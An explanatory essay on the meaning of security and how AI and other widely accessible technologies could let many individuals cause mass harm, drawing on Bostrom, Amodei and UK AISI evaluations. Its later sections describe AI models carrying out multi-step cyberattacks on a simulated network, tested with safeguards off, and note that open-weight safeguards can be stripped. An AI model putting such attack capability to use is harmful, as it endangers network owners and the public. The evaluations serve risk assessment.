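# What security means when dangerous capabilities become widely accessible

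## What does security mean, and why has it depended on the state?

People are secure when they can expect to keep their lives, health, belongings and way of living. Political philosophers have long considered security one of government's first duties, and modern states provide most of it through armies, police, courts and intelligence services. This arrangement depends partly on technology. For most of history, a person acting alone could kill a few others at most, and destruction on a larger scale required an army, a treasury or an industrial base. A government could therefore keep track of most serious dangers by watching other governments and a modest number of organised groups.

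Newer technologies put that fact in doubt. Anyone can copy software for breaking into computer systems at almost no cost, artificial intelligence (AI) models can help people use it, and some biologists fear that a small team will one day be able to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The worry is about non-state actors, which are individuals or groups who act without any government's authority, such as lone hackers, criminal gangs and armed movements. Many of the tools are also dual-use, meaning that they have both beneficial and harmful uses. A program that finds weak points in a hospital's network can help engineers repair them or an extortionist exploit them. How the spread of such tools affects security depends on what security is, a question that scholars neglected for a surprisingly long time.

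### Damage to what people already have

The international relations scholar Arnold Wolfers was one of the few to take up this question early, in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952). He complained that politicians could label whatever policy they favoured "national security", but he still thought the term had meaning. In his account, security means some protection of values that a nation has already acquired, and a nation can have more or less of it, as it can of wealth or power.

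In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) found that hardly anyone had improved on this in the following forty-five years. He thought students of security had mostly studied military force and had used the word "security" as a label without analysing the concept. He changed Wolfers's phrase, "the absence of threats to acquired values", to "a low probability of damage to acquired values".

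Baldwin thought the change did not alter Wolfers's meaning much, but he made it to account for threats such as earthquakes. Governments respond to the threat of military attack with deterrence, which makes an attack less likely by leading the potential attacker to expect punishment. They respond to earthquakes with building codes, which reduce the damage without making earthquakes less frequent. If security were strictly the absence of threats, building well would not make a town on a fault line any more secure, but under Baldwin's wording it makes the town much more secure even though the threat remains. By the same reasoning, a society could be fairly secure while people who wish it harm are still at large.

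Two questions are enough, for Baldwin, to fix the concept: security for whom, and for which values? He accepts a wide range of answers to both. The "whom" may be one person, a state or the whole international system, and the values may include physical safety, economic welfare, autonomy or peace of mind. Anyone who wants to compare policies has to answer five more questions:

- How much security?
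- From what threats?
- By what means?
- At what cost?
- Over what period?

The question of how much security to seek has met the most resistance. Baldwin argues that nobody can attain absolute security, so governments have to decide how much is enough, which he sees as an ordinary problem of dividing scarce resources among competing aims. He cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who held instead that a country is either secure or insecure and that "We cannot have partial security." Cost matters for the same reason, since whatever a society spends on security it takes from something else. The best policy also depends on the period considered. A high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a household from its neighbours this year, but over twenty years the household may do better to make friends with them.

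Baldwin does not ask for all seven answers every time someone uses the word "security", but he warns against defining it too broadly. If security covers every threat to everything a state values, it means almost the same as national welfare, and the term no longer helps distinguish one policy aim from another.

In a case like the hospital's, whether a ban increases security depends on whose security is meant, against whom, and for how long. Suppose a government bans, on national security grounds, the program that finds weak points in networks. The ban may protect large hospitals that employ their own specialists but leave small clinics worse off, because they relied on the free program to test their systems. It may also work for only a year, until criminals have written their own version.

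### Safety, fear and assurance

Wolfers also distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to acquired values, from subjective security, the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. The two can differ. After the First World War the French demanded extra guarantees against Germany because they believed they were in exceptional danger, while other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment. Even such an assessment is a judgement because, as Wolfers admitted, nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively.

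He also suggested, as a guess for others to test, that nations are most sensitive to threats if they have recently been attacked, or if they have been very safe for a long time and are suddenly in danger. He thought the United States had been slow to notice its exposure before the Second World War and might, by 1952, be swinging towards excessive alarm. His guess is still a useful caution for any society that was long safe because potential attackers were weak, since it could plausibly underestimate or overestimate new threats.

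In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from a minimal definition of security, which he calls the "pure safety conception". On this view, becoming more secure against terrorism just means becoming less likely to be killed or injured by terrorists. Waldron thinks this definition captures something essential but leaves too much out.

One thing the pure safety conception leaves out is what Waldron calls a person's mode of life, meaning their daily routines and the career, family and education they reasonably hope for. He imagines people who are safe from attack only because they spend much of their time cowering in sealed rooms. Their risk of death may be very low, but Waldron denies that anyone would or should call them secure. He extends the point to property, because people's possessions support the lives they have planned. This matters a great deal for attacks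 on computers, which can empty savings accounts or stop wages for a month without injuring anybody. Such an attack hardly counts as a loss of security under the pure safety conception, but most victims would say it had made them less secure.

Waldron holds that fear is itself part of insecurity, whether or not the danger has grown. This makes it hard to decide how a government should respond when fear exceeds the danger. Suppose that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as the frequency of attacks in Israel would have warranted. Refusing to calm them with measures fit for Israel seems condescending towards people who really are afraid, but adopting those measures might mean locking up innocent members of a minority. Waldron still rejects dropping fear from the concept and counting only deaths and injuries, because "We should not define our concepts just to avoid difficult questions."

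Waldron's case for including assurance is stronger, because it does not depend on how anxious anyone feels. Most of what people want to do with their lives takes years, and someone who survives a decade of danger by luck has been safe but could not have planned on it. Waldron draws on the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that human beings, unlike other animals, live by expectation, and that the fear of losing what we have can stop us from enjoying it. In *The concept of security in political Violence*, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale similarly concludes that physical safety is necessary but not sufficient for security, because people also need to be able to plan with some confidence that their homes, freedom and families will not suddenly disappear. She gives the example of a state that keeps its citizens physically safe by feeding, clothing and policing them, but undermines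 their security by subjecting them to a campaign of psychological fear.

Waldron still places safety at the core of the concept and calls its place there "irreducible and non-negotiable". Combining his additions with Baldwin's wording, we can define security as a low probability of damage to things people already have and value, together with some assurance that the probability will stay low. That assurance has to have grounds, because if a feeling of confidence were enough, a government could make its citizens more secure by hiding dangers from them.

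### The sovereign and the monopoly of force

Thomas Hobbes also found assurance missing from life without government. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of a decade of civil war in England. He argued that people are roughly equal because, although they differ in strength, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Everybody can therefore hope to take what somebody else has, and everybody knows it. The reasonable course is then to strike first, even for someone who would happily have lived in peace.

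Hobbes called the result war, by which he meant any period when people are known to be ready to fight and there is "no assurance to the contrary", even if they are not constantly fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a war nobody builds, farms or trades on any scale, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds.

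Hobbes's remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. In an earlier book, *The Elements of Law*, he explained what security means under such a power, and Waldron regards the passage as the closest Hobbes came to a definition. A man may consider himself secure when, as far as he can foresee, the sovereign's power could deter anyone who might use violence against him.

That promise is modest. Hobbes's subjects can still kill one another, and they are secure because each potential killer has reason to fear the sovereign's punishment. The promise therefore fails when a killer does not care about punishment or expects never to be found. Hobbes knew that some such people existed, and pointed out that his readers locked their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, although they had laws and armed officers to avenge any injury. A sovereign can tolerate a few such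 people as long as each can do only limited damage. The equality Hobbes described meets that condition, since it allows a weak man with a knife to kill a strong one but not a whole town.

Baldwin disagrees with the conclusion, often drawn by readers of Hobbes, that security must come before every other aim because people need it to enjoy anything else. People also need breathable air and drinkable water, but nobody infers that a government should spend without limit on water. The more security people have, the less an extra amount is worth to them. Hobbes's argument is therefore a powerful reason to have a sovereign, but much less useful to a government that already keeps order and is deciding whether to take one more precaution.

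There is also an economic reason why the job fell to governments. The economist Mancur Olson, whom Waldron quotes, observed that defence and policing reach practically everyone in a country once they exist, so nobody can feasibly withhold them from people who refuse to pay. A private seller would struggle to collect the money, and a state can tax. (Waldron doubts that everyone in fact receives an equal share of the protection.)

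In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its characteristic means, and thought it useless to define it by its aims. For Weber, a state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a certain territory. Other people may use force only so far as the state allows it, as when the law permits self-defence. The monopoly is on legitimate force, so an ordinary murder, which is illegal and which the police investigate, does not break it.

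In his lecture, Weber also said that ruling requires control of the material goods needed for physical violence, a point his famous definition tends to obscure. In his history of the modern state, a monarch gradually takes power from those who hold the means of administration, war and finance in their own right, much as capitalist firms displaced independent craftsmen, until the state controls all of those means under a single head. The state's monopoly on force therefore had a physical basis as well as a legal one, because weapons that could threaten the state were expensive and the state ended up owning most of them. A law can still reserve force to the state after that physical basis has eroded, but it will then depend much more on people's willingness to obey.

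### Tools for a world of few attackers

When Waldron discusses who benefits from counter-terrorism, he states the usually unspoken assumption that there are few terrorists relative to the people they threaten. If so, stopping one cell protects many people at once. The main tools states use against violence all depend on this assumption, in different ways.

Deterrence works only if the state can identify, reach and punish the culprit. Identification is far easier when there are few suspects. Deterrence also fails against people who are willing to die or lose everything, and how much that matters depends on how many such people there are and how much harm they can do. A suicidal gunman cannot be deterred, but he lacks the means to threaten the country's survival.

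States can also stop an attack through denial, either by keeping the means from the attacker or by making the attack fail. The first approach is practical when the means are rare, bulky or hard to make, because officials can then guard the places that hold them, license the owners and inspect the records. If the same means were in every garage or on every laptop, officials would have to guard the whole society.

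Finally, policing relies largely on identifying particular suspects. Investigators infiltrate groups, follow money and listen to conversations, and they succeed because a large plot has usually needed members, funds and supplies, all of which leave traces. Watching one suspect properly takes several officers. These methods work best when only organisations can do great harm, and they are much less effective against a person who needs no accomplices or unusual purchases and so leaves fewer traces.

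Nuclear weapons show these tools working under nearly ideal conditions. There is no public evidence that a non-state actor has ever possessed one. The chief obstacle is making fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction, which takes large industrial plants. A bomb needs fewer than 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. But the group counts only 20 states that hold even one kilogram of weapons-usable material, down from 40 in 2005. Guards and inspectors can cover so few states, and after an explosion, investigators would have few possible sources of the material to consider.

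Know-how has been a much weaker barrier than access to nuclear material. Charles Ferguson and William Potter, in a 2006 report quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, judged that technically competent terrorists would meet few technological barriers in building a "gun-type" bomb, the simple design that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. However, *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), by the National Academies, the United States' main scientific advisory body, describes building an improvised bomb as challenging. On either view it makes sense to concentrate on the material. According to the National Academies, American policy centres on denying access to it and recovering any that is stolen.

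The barrier is lower for less deadly weapons. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, with no chain reaction. Suitable materials, such as cobalt and caesium, are dual-use. Industry and medicine use them in more than 150 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The National Academies therefore think terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear one. They expect it to kill far fewer people, though the economic damage could be considerable. In the nuclear field, deadlier weapons have required scarcer materials, and states have had to enforce the strictest denial only for the scarcest.

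This arrangement has to be maintained. The *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, reports growing quantities of separated plutonium, stalled progress in protecting nuclear sites against insiders, and renewed interest in weapons of mass destruction among ideological groups. Mauro Miedico, who directs the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre, told UN News (2026) that the threat "has never been so high as it is today". He went on to describe the danger of a drone carrying a dirty bomb, which is a lesser weapon than a nuclear bomb, so his warning is little evidence of whether terrorists are any closer to a nuclear one.

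Denial works unusually well for fissile material because it is a physical substance. If a thief takes a kilogram, the owner has a kilogram less, and a buyer who wants more has to find another plant. A computer program or a written laboratory method can be copied at almost no cost while the original stays in place. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the bomb itself is no longer scarce.

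## What changes when many people can cause mass harm?

The thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from a true story. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need scarce fissile material. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, arranged in the right way.

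In Bostrom's version, Szilard sees the danger at once but can do very little about it. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing and won't tell them why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the American government to close every university physics department, the expelled students will speculate about the reason until some work it out, and scientists abroad will find the same effect independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In his optimistic ending, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and put up with constant surveillance and police raids. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

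In the "easy nukes" world, every ingredient of a nuclear bomb is a household item. Officials therefore have no stockpile to guard, and if a bomb goes off, they can't narrow the suspects to a short list.

### When is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom uses the story to introduce his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

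The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing a crime, even one that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and although many act largely from self-interest, a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these undeterrable actors the "apocalyptic residual".

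*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen thinks it is weak evidence against easy weapons of mass harm that none has already arisen by chance. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter occur by chance, whereas someone who understands the science can search where the danger is likely to be. He also points out that vulnerability does not depend on the laws of physics alone. Whether a microbe can start a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. A vulnerability could therefore open or close while the attackers' tools stay the same.

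Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability involves individuals. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, undeterrable actors make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Some of the other vulnerabilities he describes involve states, for example when each side in a crisis gains by striking first.

Under this definition, a more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. He then imagines that the same kind of team could instead spend the year producing a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. In that world he expects civilisation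 to end within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

At the other extreme, a technology can qualify even if no single user could devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom worries that hundreds of people with easily made bombs would each destroy a city, though one person could not plausibly destroy hundreds without getting caught.

### Why punishment is not enough

Hobbes judged security by whether the sovereign's power could deter anyone who might use violence. Every society has fallen short of that test because some people cannot be deterred. When dangerous capabilities become widely accessible, those people can do far more harm. Even if a government deterred all but one in a million of its 50 million residents, fifty people would remain undeterred. If each of them could shoot several strangers, the deaths would be terrible, but the state would survive and most residents could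 go on planning their lives. If each could destroy a city, however, together they could destroy every city in the country.

Harsher sentences and better detective work after an attack do not deter those fifty. Bostrom writes that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". Deterrence cannot bring the number of attackers down to zero, but it still matters because it stops extortionists and people with grudges from joining the fifty.

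The residents would lose assurance as well as safety, since a quiet decade would give them no grounds for expecting another.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough group will almost certainly contain someone who does. A simple formula makes the reasoning easier to examine:

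**expected successful attacks a year = capable people × share of them who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Take a hypothetical case in which one capable person in a million tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds. If 1,000 people are capable, the formula gives 0.0001 successful attacks a year, or 0.001 over ten years, and the chance of at least one success in that time is about 0.1%. If a million people are capable, there will be one attempt a year on average and one success every ten years. The chance of at least one success in ten years is then about 63%. It is less than 100% because an average of one per decade includes some lucky decades with none and some unlucky ones with two or three. (If attacks are independent and *m* is the expected number, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−m^, where e is about 2.718.)

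| Capable people | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one | Chance if half as many try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |

Nobody becomes more malicious between the top row and the bottom one. The danger grows because more people have the means.

The last column shows the effect of halving the share who try, perhaps through better mental health care or by drawing people out of violent movements. With a million capable people, the risk falls from 63% to 39%. With ten million, it hardly falls, because there are still several times more attackers than it takes to cause a disaster.

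Bostrom expects even less from such efforts. He estimates that halving the number of undeterrable actors would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. If a technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks the number each person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 15% of a world population of eight billion would take about 1,200 attackers if each could kill one million people, and a single attacker if each could kill everyone.

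An example with round numbers shows how this leads to his estimate. Suppose 10,000 people would carry out attacks, and the number required to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. The 10,000 attackers are enough in every case, so cutting them to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number required lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That doubling covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. The full range covers four steps, so halving the attackers prevents devastation with a probability of about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%. If the range covered three steps, the probability would be 10%, and if it covered six, 5%.

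The drop from 63% to 39% comes from a case where the expected number of attacks is one, which is close to where halving that number makes the most difference. Bostrom averages over many possible technologies, and for most of them half the attackers would still be too many. He allows an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. Screening a few thousand job applicants is feasible and could allow time for other measures.

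### When skill and malice come apart

Others had made parts of this argument before Bostrom. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require no rare materials or large facilities. Knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and he called the resulting danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". If he was right, the number of people able to cause mass harm could eventually approach the number who can follow instructions.

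The legal writer Benjamin Wittes treated the worry as a question about government. His *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010) opens with a scenario set in 2025, in which a graduate student secretly recreates smallpox and makes it deadlier in a university laboratory where such work has become so ordinary that nobody notices. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and the law professor Gabriella Blum extended the argument to computer networks and robots. They describe "many-to-many" threats, in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere.

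One of their examples, which Kathryn Urban discusses in American University's *Book Review*, is OxOmar, a hacker who claimed to be Saudi and attacked thousands of Israelis through their computers. It was unclear whether to treat him as a war criminal, a terrorist or an ordinary illegal hacker, and Israeli police had no authority where he said he lived. He may well have been deterrable in principle, but deterrence requires a government that can reach the offender.

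Wittes and Blum think that when many people can cause mass harm, it undermines the basic bargain of the liberal state, in which people give up some liberty to a state that can protect them. They ask whether new technology leaves Hobbes's Leviathan "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes". According to Urban's review, they still expect the state to be a primary provider of security.

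Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that attacks have been so rare because mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, and can carry out a school shooting, but probably cannot make a biological weapon.

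Amodei fears that AI will break this link by giving the loner the virologist's ability. He thinks a model might go beyond facts that anyone could look up and guide an average person through weeks or months of work, helping whenever a step went wrong, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer.

One objection is that many known terrorists have been fairly well educated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because those who succeed will be the able ones, however unusual they are among people who want to kill. His reply is logically sound, but it means that we can learn little from successful attackers about how many others failed or were discouraged. For evidence of those others, he relies on crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings, and predicts that people with the same motives would commit worse crimes if they could.

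### Do enough people want to do it?

Wittes and Blum wrote that giving powerful tools to humanity in general creates a "certainty" that some people will use them for evil. In his review of their book *The Future of Violence*, Jim Harper agreed that this is literally true but argued that it shows little, because a greater capacity for evil does not automatically lead to more evil acts. He wrote that "most people are nice" and will do nice things with technology.

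Harper's observation is compatible with the 63% risk in the example if "most" means 99.9999%. His objection to the word "certainty" is stronger, because an attack becomes nearly certain only if the three factors multiply to a large enough number, and nobody has shown that they do. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, not derived from data, at a plausible minimum for the share of people who can't be deterred. It also estimates how many such people exist, while the formula needs the number who will try in a given year.

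Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, lists only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne or anthrax-based biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, ran one in the 1990s. The other produced the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and Congress in 2001, which Amodei tentatively attributes to the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins.

Two cases in several decades could mean that almost nobody wants to do this, or that almost nobody has been able to. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people had the necessary skill throughout a period of thirty years. If one in a million of them tried each year, we would expect 0.3 attempts over the period, so seeing none would be unsurprising. Even if one in 100,000 tried each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. If ten million people had the skill, the lower rate would produce ten attempts a year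 and the higher rate a hundred. A record of few or no attempts is therefore consistent with a very dangerous future, though it does not show that such a future is likely.

Amodei considers a more careful version of Harper's objection and calls it the best one he knows. People may not choose biological attacks even if AI makes them feasible. A germ could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims, and such an attack doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. A disturbed person may also lack the patience for months of laboratory work.

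He thinks this is too flimsy to rely on. Ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Even so, he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over several years, as calculated in the table.

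The objection that few people have a motive to attack is much weaker for computer crime. Extortion pays, so it attracts people with ordinary motives, and the share who attempt it must be far higher than one in a million. Those attackers can at least be deterred, and Amodei expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological ones. Many small attacks can still reduce security if they leave people unable to count on their savings or their local hospital.

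### Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of doing it

Joy's claim that knowledge alone would suffice is easier to test, because the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass harm with chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, while Amodei puts the deaths at fourteen. The cult's attempts to use biological weapons failed, even though it had the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered.

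Danzig, Sageman and Leighton tried to find out why in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led the research, which drew on long interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). At the study's launch, he said that trained chemists could make chemical weapons by following a recipe with familiar materials, whereas biological weapons take "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, the cult's chief biologist, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Amodei says Endo tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

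Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. According to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) treats it as the main obstacle to biological weapons. On this view, spreading a written method around the world gives far fewer people the ability to use it than Joy supposed. If an organised group with a trained virologist failed, a lone beginner with the same instructions would presumably do worse.

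Aum's failure is good evidence that biological attacks were hard in the 1990s, and it should lower estimates of the chance of success, though not to zero. Danzig and his co-authors compared the world's dealings with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers turn out to be harmless but some are loaded (CNAS 2011). If the chance in the hypothetical case were 1% instead of 10%, a million capable people would still produce about a 10% risk of at least one success in ten years. Failure may not discourage attackers either. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. Each failed attempt does, however, give the police another opportunity to notice.

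The case also doesn't show whether the obstacle will last. Amodei predicts that AI will supply some of the troubleshooting a beginner would otherwise have to learn beside an expert. If it does, an attacker will need fewer colleagues, and investigators will have a smaller group to infiltrate. A model cannot give anyone steady hands or a well-equipped laboratory, so experiments are needed to find out how much of the missing skill it can replace.

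### Factors that move together

The formula is most misleading if we treat its three factors as independent, because wider access changes who the capable people are. Suppose, in line with Amodei's argument, that one in a million newcomers would attempt an attack each year, compared with one in ten million experts. Going from 1,000 experts to a million newcomers then multiplies attempts by 10,000, rather than the 1,000 we would get if the share were constant. But the newcomers are also likely to be less skilled. If only one in a thousand of their attempts succeeds, compared with one in ten for the experts, successful attacks rise a hundredfold.

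Attackers also copy one another. Bostrom expects more people to think of destroying a city after somebody has done it. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and became rarer in the following decades as mass shootings increased, though no change in technology explains the shift. If mass attacks follow trends like these, they will come in clusters. For the same average number of attacks, clustering makes a decade with no attacks more likely than the table implies, but it also means that a first attack would be a sign that others may soon follow.

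Governments can also influence motives, sometimes for the worse. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates more undeterrable actors. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens, but the possibility matters for any plan to prevent attacks through surveillance. If surveillance halved attackers' chance of success but the resentment it caused doubled the share of people who tried, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same.

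Nobody has a good way to measure that share in advance. Researchers can learn more about the other two factors by giving people of ordinary skill the latest tools and watching how far they get.

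## How widely available are dangerous capabilities today?

In the formula for expected attacks, the number of capable people and their chance of success both depend on the tools they can get. To estimate either, we have to ask separately whether a capability exists, who can obtain it, and whether it works outside a test. Nuclear bombs exist and work, but only a few governments have them. A hacking program may be free to everyone and still fail against a company whose staff are watching their network.

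### How capabilities spread

A capability rarely stays with the first people to have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how this happens with AI. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power. What a developer gets for the money depends on how many computing operations a dollar buys and on how much performance the training method gets out of them. In simplified notation:

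**performance = a(h(investment))**

Here *h* turns dollars into operations and *a* turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and methods get better. The same performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. The same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Two trends roughly account for this. Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, which would cut the cost fourfold over four years. Better methods halved the operations needed for image recognition every nine months, which would cut it about fortyfold over the same period. Together, they would cut the cost about 160-fold.

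On this account, the developers who spend the most reach a new capability first. Smaller companies can afford it later, and individuals eventually can too. By then the leaders usually have more capable models, partly because they keep spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The leaders lose their advantage at a task only when extra performance stops being useful for it. The delay gives governments some warning, because they can see what the leading models do before most people can build anything similar.

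The warning is shorter if people can get a finished model without training one. Many developers sell access through an online service, which lets them monitor customers, cut them off or close the service entirely. Some publish a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the parameters. Pilz and colleagues also expect rival companies, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal parameters. Training methods spread through leaks and employees who change jobs, and rivals can discover a method independently even if its developer keeps it secret.

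### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. A full takeover takes 32 steps across about twenty computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

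Those models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before its release. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has since released the parameters under a custom licence, TechInformed reports.

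| Model | Type | Date (2026) | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | Closed | April | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models at Kimi K3's release | Closed | July | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short, separate hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

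The estimate predates Kimi K3, but the table is consistent with it, since Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One long attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At the lowest price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

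Kimi K3 was much weaker on ExploitBench, a harder test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser and measures how far it can exploit them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

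UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who has a model's parameters can usually remove its safeguards. The test therefore shows a wide gap in capability between the closed models and Kimi K3, but the gap in what a criminal could get them to do may be narrower.

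### From practice networks to real ones

The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. The models start with access to the network, nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers built in a route to the end. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks.

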